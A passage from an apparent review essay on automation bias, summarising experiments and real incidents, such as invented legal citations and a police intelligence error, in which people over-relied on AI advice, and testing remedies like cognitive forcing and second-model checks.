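The second study had 485 participants, 228 of whom had a 30-second limit for each question. The third had 450 participants. For each right answer, 238 of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery, and they were told after every question whether they had been right. The table covers only questions on which people consulted the AI. The last column gives sensitivity, calculated with the earlier formula and counting the rejection of a wrong answer as a hit.

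| Study and condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 80% | 0.6 |
| 2, no time limit | 80% | 75% | 0.2 |
| 2, 30 seconds | 67% | 72% | −0.1 |
| 3, no payment or feedback | 88% | 80% | 0.3 |
| 3, payment and feedback | 92% | 58% | 1.2 |

Under the time limit, people followed fewer of the AI's right answers but no more of its wrong ones. The difference between these two effects could be due to chance. It could also reflect people running out of time, since Shaw and Nave counted a missing answer as incorrect. The slightly negative sensitivity doesn't mean that hurried people preferred wrong answers. People in this study could barely tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, with or without the limit.

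Time pressure looked more harmful when Shaw and Nave pooled all three studies. When hurried people consulted the AI and it gave a wrong answer, they rejected it and found the right one only 6% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than the comparison group. In another 14% of cases, they rejected the AI's answer but still got the question wrong. They followed the AI in the remaining 80%, compared with 72% in the table. Shaw and Nave don't explain the difference, though leaving out people who ran out of time might account for it. Haste seems to have made it harder for people to find the right answer, even when they rejected the AI's.

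Payment and feedback helped people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. They followed fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones, but still followed more than half of the wrong ones.

Every participant in that group received both payment and feedback, so the study can't separate their effects. Payment alone helped only somewhat in the experiments on saying "I don't know", which suggests that feedback mattered here too. An engineer handling an outage has a strong incentive to be right but may get no feedback when a diagnosis is wrong.

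### Ten seconds per image

Time pressure had a subtler effect on the pathology experts in the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and later with an AI's estimate. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images.

The researchers defined automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one type of DNA test requires. They counted a case when the expert's first estimate was on the correct side of the threshold but the AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%. There were 19 cases with the countdown and 19 without it, so time pressure did not make them more frequent.

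In these cases, the countdown appeared to make the experts' final estimates worse. They were wrong by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. However, each average comes from only 19 estimates that varied widely, and a rough calculation shows that a gap this large could easily arise by chance.

Better evidence comes from how far all the estimates moved toward the AI's. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), the average was 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it, a difference unlikely to be chance. A difference this small can leave most estimates on the same side of the threshold, which may be why the number of cases didn't change.

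The pathology figure of 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert started out wrong, so it is not comparable with the 80% of wrong answers that people followed in the first study by Shaw and Nave. It may also overstate the AI's influence, because an expert who judges an image again after two weeks might cross the threshold without any advice.

### Advice before or after a first answer

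People may rely on AI more under time pressure if they see its advice before forming an opinion. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested this with logic puzzles in which people chose medicines for sick aliens. Some participants saw an AI's recommendation and explanation along with the puzzle. Others answered first and could change their answer after seeing the advice. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

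In the main experiment, 316 participants each worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, either with or without an on-screen timer. The timer showed a recommended time of 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when that time was up, but participants could keep working. Over-reliance here means giving the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or second-best.

| When people saw the advice | Over-reliance without timers | Over-reliance with timers | Seconds per puzzle without timers | Seconds per puzzle with timers |
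|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | 41% | 59% | 76 | 41 |
| After a first answer | 36% | 44% | 79 | 55 |

Time pressure clearly raised over-reliance among people who saw the AI's advice with the puzzle. The increase was smaller and less certain among people who answered before seeing the advice. Accuracy under time pressure was still about the same in both groups, partly because a second-best medicine earned half a point and partly because people who relied on the AI also accepted its good recommendations.

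Answering first seemed to help some people more than others. A third group saw advice alongside some puzzles, after giving their own answer on others, and not at all on the rest. Swaroop and colleagues separately analyzed the half of participants who over-relied most. On hard timed puzzles, this half scored 70% when they had to answer first and 55% when the advice came with the puzzle. The researchers did this analysis after the experiment, so the result needs to be tested in a new one.

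An earlier experiment with 159 people did not find a significant rise in over-reliance under time pressure. Each person worked through four five-minute blocks, alternating between blocks with and without timers. People who had worked with timers stayed fast in later blocks without them, so the comparison no longer showed how unhurried people would behave.

This persistence could matter more in an investigation than the original deadline. Once orders resume, the engineer has time to check the report but may keep working at the pace of the outage. The experiment ran for only 20 minutes, so it doesn't show how long the habit lasts, but pausing after the emergency would take little time.

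### Why the results conflict

Earlier results also conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced it. The difference may depend partly on whether people already have their own answer. According to Swaroop and colleagues, Cao and colleagues found that giving people less time to revise their first answer usually made them rely less on AI, while shortening the time before the first answer had no consistent effect. Under time pressure, an engineer who already suspects the certificate might dismiss the report, whereas one with no theory might accept it.

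It also matters whether following the AI saves time. In the alien task, the advice was already on the screen, and copying it was faster than working through the rules. In Shaw and Nave's studies, people under time pressure had to open a chat and ask for an answer within 30 seconds. Participants consulted the AI on 50% of questions with the time limit and 54% without it, so the limit did not clearly increase use.

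The source of the time pressure may also matter. Countdowns are easy to use in experiments, but Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually hurry because they have many cases to get through. They therefore face a heavy workload as well as time pressure, and the combined effect could be larger than that of a countdown alone.

The findings on accuracy are more consistent. Good advice makes up for some of the accuracy people lose when they rush. In the table's two rows for Shaw and Nave, "AI users" means people who consulted the AI on at least two questions.

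| Study and measure | Alone, unhurried | Alone, hurried | With AI, unhurried | With AI, hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues: average score, advice shown with the puzzle | 66% | 51% | 77% | 74% |
| Rosbach and colleagues: average error, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Shaw and Nave: right answers, AI correct | 47% | 33% | 80% | 71% |
| Shaw and Nave: right answers, AI wrong | 47% | 33% | 20% | 12% |

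In the alien puzzles, time pressure lowered people's scores by 15 points when they worked alone and by 3 when they saw AI advice from the start. Time pressure also lowered scores less with AI advice in the pathology results, but that difference could be due to chance.

Based on Shaw and Nave's figures, hurried AI users would do as well as hurried people without AI if the assistant were right on about 35% of the questions. To do as well as unhurried people without AI, they would need it to be right on about 59%. These rough estimates assume that people who chose to use the AI would otherwise have done as well as everyone else, and they apply only to these trick questions, on which most people do badly alone.

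Current assistants easily pass that mark on many kinds of question, so using one in an emergency can be sensible even when there is no time to check its answer. Reversing the update was reasonable while the shop was losing orders, since the engineer could easily put it back. Blaming the update in the incident record was a separate decision, and by then the engineer had time to read the payment connection's logs.

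## Evidence from professional investigations

The shop engineer knows how servers work, is responsible for the outcome and is losing real orders. Most people in the experiments described so far lacked at least one of these, so professionals might be harder to mislead. Expertise alone doesn't seem to be enough to prevent over-reliance, since the pathology experts also moved their estimates toward an AI's figure. But they judged single images, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

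### Physicians who received wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this most directly in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual medical resources. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive recommendations without errors. The other half received recommendations with planted errors for three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who didn't know who had received which advice, graded the answers.

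| Measure | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the 14.4-point gap in first-choice diagnoses would have been about 29 points on the other three. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect of reading a wrong recommendation may have been even larger.

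However, no group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show that flawed AI is worse than none. The gap between the groups combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice, because even a physician who ignored every wrong recommendation would have missed the help that the other group received on those cases. An assistant that is wrong in half of all cases is also far less reliable than current ones.

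Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, again with errors in three of six cases. Both groups saw the errors, but only one saw warnings about them, so the trial isn't a replication and can't confirm the size of the original loss.

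Unaltered AI advice seems to help or make little difference on average. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In the first, physicians with GPT-4 reasoned no better than physicians with conventional resources. In the second, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In the third, published in 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether physicians saw its output before or after forming their own opinion.

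### Errors that physicians would have made anyway

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) examined a task closer to a multi-step investigation. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose conditions were deliberately hard to diagnose. The physicians had to decide what to ask and which examinations to do. In 140 of the consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions and examinations during the conversation.

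The assistant also ran in the other 120 consultations with its output hidden from the physicians, so the researchers could see how often physicians reached the AI's wrong diagnosis on their own.

| When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong | Physician's first diagnosis matched it |
|---|---|
| Physician saw the suggestion | 29 of 51 (57%) |
| Physician didn't see it | 19 of 47 (40%) |

A difficult case can mislead a physician and an AI in the same way, and the second row shows that physicians made many of the same mistakes on their own. The 57% is therefore not the rate at which physicians adopted the AI's errors. The adjusted difference between the rows is 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −3 to 37, so the suggestions may have misled physicians often or not at all. Because the assistant made these errors itself, the result is more realistic but less precise than one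 based on planted errors.

Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. Overall, they included the correct one in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without it. Consultations took about 11% longer with AI. On the easiest quarter of cases, physicians did somewhat better without AI, though the researchers treat that comparison as exploratory.

Two features of the study favour the assistant. The physicians without AI could not look anything up, though they could in a real clinic, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

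### How far expertise protects

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions did less damage to the ratings of more experienced radiologists. The 27 radiologists in the study rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

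| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so those cases alone would give an employer no reason to prefer an experienced reader.

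Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, reported more hopeful results. They showed 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians photographs of skin conditions with an AI's diagnosis. Some participants also saw an explanation written by a language model. Members of the public only had to distinguish a harmless mole from a melanoma, but their accuracy fell by 21 percentage points when the AI's diagnosis was wrong and came with a written explanation. The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease, and wrong advice barely changed their accuracy.

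In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that an expert can test an explanation against existing knowledge, while a less experienced person may treat it as part of the evidence. That is plausible, but the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

The researchers also compared the physicians with 320 medical students on the same task and found that a larger share of the students were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was right. This measure has a similar weakness. Each physician saw an average of about 2.5 wrong AI diagnoses. At 11.5% accuracy, someone who ignored the AI on those cases would have about a 74% chance of getting them all wrong and looking deferential. The difference between students and physicians may therefore reflect knowledge of skin disease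 as much as resistance to bad advice.

Expertise can also limit how much people gain from AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the improvement. Novices therefore have the most to gain from an assistant but may be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

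### Physicians who read the sources

Professionals might avoid relying on wrong AI answers by checking the evidence behind them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026) had 46 physicians who work in dermatology each answer 16 multiple-choice questions. After giving a first answer, the physicians saw an AI's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They had to judge whether each passage supported the AI's answer before they could keep or change their own.

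Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Whether they followed the AI depended heavily on what they made of the passages.

| Physician's view of the passages | Started wrong, switched to the AI's right answer | Started right, kept it despite the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the AI | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supported the AI | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

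Relying on the passages was sensible. When most of the physicians who rated a question saw support for the AI's answer, the AI was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% when they saw none. But a passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer. Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a passage supported a wrong one.

The shop engineer could make the same mistake by opening the update's release notes, which the report might cite. The notes would show that the update went live at the time given in the report, but not that it stopped the orders.

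Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad passages at random, so they can't show that the passages caused physicians to switch. Physicians saw the AI's answer before they rated the passages, and those already inclined to accept it may have read the passages more generously. The result for wrong answers is also based on only 48 decisions. A better experiment would attach supporting, merely relevant and contradictory passages to the same answers.

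### Analysts in a security centre

These medical studies used written or simulated cases, so no patient could come to harm. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied analysts doing their real jobs in a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. It recorded 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 over ten months from May 2023.

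The largest share of the questions, 31%, concerned commands. An analyst would paste in a command that had run on a customer's computer and ask what it did. Another 22% asked for help with writing, such as rewording an alert, and 11% concerned code. About three-quarters of the conversations with more than one question had only two or three. Use grew from fewer than ten questions a day to more than 30, although 34 of the 45 analysts used the model only lightly.

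Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used GPT-4 to make sense of evidence and made the decisions themselves. CSIRO, the Australian science agency, likewise says in its account of the study that analysts preferred evidence and context that supported their own decisions. This is encouraging, but the model was poorly placed to make decisions because it had no access to the internet or the company's systems, and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data.

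Keeping the final decision also protects an analyst less than it seems. Suppose the analyst asks what a command does, and the model describes a malicious command as a routine backup. The analyst then closes the alert because of that explanation, even though the model never recommended closing it. The study is good evidence of what professionals ask, but it can't show how often they accept errors, because the researchers did not systematically assess GPT-4's answers or follow what analysts did with them.

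*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for reports and summaries but rejected them for core decisions, such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. One said a model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft because it had no information about the backup schedule. Such false alarms waste time, but practitioners worried more that over-reliance would lead them to miss real attacks.

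Practitioners' own examples show how hard it can be to check a model's answers. One practitioner couldn't read a log from an unfamiliar wireless device and gave it to a model along with the device's documentation. The practitioner said the model helped a great deal, but someone who can't read a log will also struggle to notice what the model leaves out.

Others had already handed some decisions to a language model. The head of security at a company with more than 150,000 employees used one to sort alerts about "impossible travellers", accounts that log in from distant places within an implausibly short time. An analyst argued that acting late is riskier than acting wrongly, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The same reasoning justified reversing the shop's update, but it doesn't apply to an alert that the model wrongly dismisses, because people may never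 look at it again.

The practitioners were describing their own work and may have exaggerated how carefully they check. The interviewers also presented over-reliance as one of five risks to discuss, which may have made it more prominent. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes more direct evidence from an experiment in which researchers tested incident summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote on its own often omitted critical details or got facts wrong. Analysts who worked on the summaries with the model could save effort and produce more readable and consistent ones.

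Software developers also have the expertise to check an agent's work but don't always use it. For example, several developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on tests passing.

### A football match that never took place

Single incidents show that a failure can happen in professional work, but not how often it does.

In October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from attending a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had given the group an intelligence assessment that referred to an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and the London club West Ham, which had never taken place.

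The decision caused a political dispute, and people outside the force began to examine the evidence. In early January 2026, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee that the false match came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. Days later, he corrected this in a letter to the committee, saying that the match came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

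The person who used Copilot, or anyone who reviewed the assessment, could have caught the error with a quick check of West Ham's past matches. But the match Copilot reported fitted the case the force was making. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the force's work for the home secretary and found signs of confirmation bias. A reviewer who already expects trouble from a group of supporters has little reason to question one more example of it.

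The false match was only one of several problems with the force's evidence, so it would be wrong to say that Copilot caused the ban. The chief constable's mistaken account to Parliament suggests that, by then, senior officers could not tell which statements in their own assessment came from an AI, so they could not easily have singled those out for checking.

### Court cases that don't exist

Invented legal citations should be among the easiest AI errors to catch, because a lawyer can usually search a legal database and find out within minutes whether a cited decision exists.

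In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York federal case about an injury on a flight, the passenger's lawyers filed a document in 2023 that cited several decisions invented by ChatGPT. The airline's lawyers told the court they could not find those decisions. Judge Kevin Castel fined the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Castel's decision shows how several possible checks failed. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and ChatGPT said it was. Schwartz could not find that case elsewhere but supposed that it might be unpublished or hard to access, an example of the discounting described earlier. Peter LoDuca, the colleague who signed the document, did not read the cited decisions.

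Schwartz told the court that he had not believed ChatGPT could make up cases. The checking model explains why this mistake was so damaging. Suppose a search takes two minutes and always exposes an invented case, and missing one creates 40 hours of extra work for the lawyer. Searching is then worthwhile if the chance that the case is invented is above 2/2,400, or about 0.08%. Someone who puts the chance at zero has no reason to search, even if the search is quick and the consequences of missing an invented case are serious.

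That explanation is less convincing for later cases, since lawyers have had years of warnings. Some may be in a hurry, and others may assume that a colleague has checked. Long filings also contain many citations to check, most of which may be real. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It listed more than 500 decisions by the end of 2025. The count can't be converted into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI.

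Courts are also unusually well placed to catch mistakes, because the other side has a strong incentive to look for them. The shop has no such opponent to read the engineer's incident record. Even in court, the errors that come to light are probably the ones that are easy to find. If a lawyer cites a real decision for something it doesn't say, the citation will pass a database search, and an opponent will have to read the decision to notice the error.

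### Human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include many systems used in policing, courts, recruitment and medicine. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

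These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an EU amendment postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as in recruitment or policing, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. An ordinary assistant that investigates a shop's lost orders would probably not count as high-risk.

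Knowing that AI can be wrong may not be enough to prevent over-reliance. The physicians in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues had recently spent 20 hours learning about AI, including how to evaluate its output, and still did worse when its advice was wrong. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced this effect, but it did not eliminate it.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each independently caught 60% of errors, together they would catch 84%. But two people comparing the same poor photographs may well make the same mistake, and the second check would then add much less.

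## What reduces over-reliance

A second verifier doubles the work of a check, so most researchers have tried to help one person check better. They have changed the wording of the answer, what the user thinks before seeing it, the check itself, and what the user learns over time. Some of these remedies mainly make people more suspicious, so a fair test has to measure how often people reject right answers, how often they accept wrong ones, and how long they take.

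Few tests of remedies for over-reliance resemble an investigation. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most remedies target decisions with a correct and an incorrect option, and that fewer address continuous work with an assistant. In its experiment, people relied less on an AI for writing after being told about values it might have, which is an improvement only if the text they rejected was poor.

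### Changing the answer

An assistant that sounds doubtful when it is likely to be wrong shows the user what to check, and this takes almost no extra time. But Fregosi and colleagues found with logic puzzles that people also ignore correct advice given with low confidence. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), earlier research found that people over-rely less on answers that open with "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depends on the phrasing.

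More detailed warnings aren't necessarily better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, for example, showing uncertainty word by word did not help people focus their checks on the answers that were incorrect.

Sources may reduce over-reliance more than explanations do. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes research in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while sources helped people accept the right ones and discouraged them from accepting the wrong ones. But a source has to address the disputed point. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians often gave up a correct answer when they thought a passage supported the AI's wrong one.

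Better wording would probably not have helped the shop engineer, because the agent never opened the logs that contradicted its conclusion and so had little basis for a warning.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where it includes checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and requirements to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They argued that people form a general opinion of how competent an AI is and follow or ignore it accordingly, and rarely weigh each explanation it gives.

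In the outage, cognitive forcing would have the engineer write down a likely cause before opening the report, which requires recalling how an order travels through the shop's systems. If the report named a different cause, the engineer would have a reason to look for evidence that could decide between the two. If it named the same cause, nothing would prompt a closer look, so the method helps least when the user and the assistant make the same mistake.

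Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of showing people an AI's suggestions. In the first, people answered on their own, then saw the suggestion and could revise their answer. In the second, the suggestion appeared after a 30-second delay, and in the third, it appeared only if people clicked a button. The 199 participants, all online workers, looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove on 75% of the questions. On the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and picked the next highest.

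The table covers the choice of ingredient to remove. The middle column combines two ordinary designs that showed the advice and an explanation immediately. The last row is calculated from the other averages.

| Outcome | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
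| Chose correctly on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Cognitive forcing helped people resist wrong advice, but on questions where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. It also seems to have made them reject some right advice. The estimated loss of five points could be due to chance, but it would explain why overall accuracy hardly changed.

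If the same gains and losses applied to other assistants, forcing people to think before every answer would raise overall accuracy only when the assistant was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. Current assistants are wrong less often than that on many kinds of question. Cognitive forcing therefore makes more sense for a few answers that much later work depends on than for everything an assistant writes.

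The three versions didn't differ detectably from one another. People rated them as more complex than the ordinary designs (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the differences in trust and preference between these versions and the ordinary designs could easily be due to chance.

Their conclusion that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking holds for the complete answer, which included choosing the best replacement, but both groups improved at choosing which ingredient to remove. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy such thinking improved from 8% to 29% on that choice, and the others improved from 9% to 26%.

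Some evidence from other tasks supports having people answer before they see the AI's advice. In an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure over-relied less when they did this. But people could attempt those puzzles in a minute or so. An engineer may have no useful hypothesis after a minute, and could anchor on a poor one.

### Questioning the plan

Another form of cognitive forcing leaves out part of the AI's explanation so users have to work out the rest. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report that partial explanations, and explanations that compare the AI's choice with an alternative, have reduced over-reliance and sometimes helped people learn. They also warn that adding explanations to an already long output could overload the reader.

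A gap in an explanation can help only if the reader notices it. The outage report included no reason for ruling out the certificate or the payment connection, and the engineer did not notice the omission. A designer who uses partial explanations would have to mark what is missing and ask the user to supply it.

Ghosh and colleagues tested a different approach, in which people answered questions about an AI's plan. Each of the 214 participants reviewed five pieces of writing, such as an analysis of product reviews, for which GPT-4o had produced a plan and a draft. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps.

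The researchers divided participants into four groups:

- The assumptions group chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed there, either from a list or in their own words.
- The what-if group named the most critical step and considered how the result would change if that step failed or were different.
- A third group answered both questions.
- The control group answered neither.

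Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers recorded over-reliance when someone accepted a flawed draft. The assumptions group over-relied least and the what-if group most. Only the difference in over-reliance between these two groups was unlikely to be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that either question is better than no question. The abstract's statement that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" is too strong.

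A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. It found that the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. But it also reversed the original order of all four groups and made people look more accurate on flawed drafts than on sound ones, the opposite of what the raw figures show. If the analysis mistakenly counted inaccurate feedback as accurate, that would explain both reversals, and the adjusted results would favour the assumptions question. However, nothing in the paper indicates such a mistake, so the result remains uncertain.

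The questions did not detectably increase overall workload. People who answered both rated them as more helpful than people who answered only one did, but showed no detectable difference in over-reliance. A company that chose a remedy by asking users what helped could therefore choose one that does not reduce over-reliance.

In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant didn't know where to begin checking a draft. Prompted by the assumptions question, this person went back to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI had assumed it had information the task did not provide. The same question might have led the shop engineer to ask whether the agent had seen every relevant log.

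### Asking another model

Making answers easier to check has worked better, at least on the mazes Vasconcelos and colleagues used. The verification button and the list of requirements and assumptions described earlier were also meant to make checking easier, but experiments on them did not show that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

A second AI model can do much of the checking. The user can ask it to criticise the first answer or to answer the question independently, as one of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues did.

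Agreement between two models is stronger evidence that an answer is correct if the models don't make the same mistakes. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each model is wrong 10% of the time.

| First model's errors that the second repeats | How often they agree | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 82% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 5.6% |
| 90% | 98% | 9.2% |

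The more errors the models share, the more often they agree, and the weaker their agreement is as evidence that an answer is correct. In the last row, they agree almost all the time, but the answers they agree on are barely more reliable than a single model's. A user who sees only how often they agree might think more frequent agreement is stronger evidence.

Models can share errors because they learned from the same misleading web pages, because the question contains a false premise, or because they lack the same evidence. Five models that received only the logs the first agent had collected would have no record of the refused connections, so all five could blame the update.

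The experiments described earlier suggest these limits matter. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, consulting other AI sources did not detectably help people when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because the questions were especially likely to lead different AIs to the same mistake. In Sion and April's small experiment, a fresh session of the same model did better than a model from another company, so starting a new session may matter more than switching companies.

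In the study by Queen and colleagues, human reviewers also found more planted errors when a second AI system helped them. The reviewers with this help had the first agent's full records too, so the records may have helped as much as the second system did.

A critic can also reject sound arguments. Park and colleagues told a model to look for missing premises, and it found 90% of the missing steps but objected to half of the flawless arguments. If one report in ten had a missing step, only about 17% of this critic's objections would be justified. Investigating every objection would waste a lot of an engineer's time, and an engineer who learned to ignore them would get no benefit from the critic.

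### Lessons about AI

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a short lesson with 36 students in their last year of high school in Estonia. About half of them read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it, with screenshots of its mistakes. They spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading. The others read only a general introduction, for an average of 0.9 minutes.

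The students then saw eight maths puzzles with answers from ChatGPT, four of them wrong, and decided whether to use each answer. Across both groups, they accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers. The last row of the table shows sensitivity, calculated with the earlier formula.

| | Without the lesson | With the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected right answers | 19.1% | 36.8% |
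| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Students who took the lesson accepted slightly fewer wrong answers, which could easily be chance, but they also rejected more right answers, which is harder to dismiss. The lesson seems to have made them warier but no better at spotting errors. They spent no more time on their decisions than the other students. However, the study had so few students that it could have missed a moderate benefit.

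Students also often failed to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one, solving the puzzle correctly in only 22 of 69 cases. Similarly, an engineer who rules out the update still has to identify the certificate as the cause.

Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce over-reliance. Reading about AI may therefore help in some settings, but practice may help more. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils discussed common faults in AI answers, then practised predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the reply and deciding what to ask next.

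Two days after the workshop, 76 pupils who had attended and 40 others used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these left out important information. The workshop group accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, while the other group accepted 66.7%. After accepting a poor prompt, the workshop group asked follow-up questions 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other group. Both groups accepted good prompts about equally often, but the workshop group was better at judging the replies and gave modestly better final answers.

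This result is more encouraging because the pupils became more selective rather than rejecting more answers overall. But the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed from the start. Poor prompts also tend to produce vague or incomplete replies, which are easier to recognise as flawed than a detailed report with the wrong cause. The workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources.

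Knowing more about AI may make some people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that people with more AI literacy overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT more than others did. Buçinca and colleagues write that, in medicine, measures that make doctors think at the moment of a decision have improved diagnosis more than teaching them about biases in advance. People can also learn from feedback on real answers, but experiments by Jones and colleagues showed that a good record can make people more likely to accept the next error.

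### Assistants that ask instead of tell

An assistant could also teach people to reach their own conclusions. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) studied how well people judge without the assistant afterward in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines and their pictures were real or fake. In each session, they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

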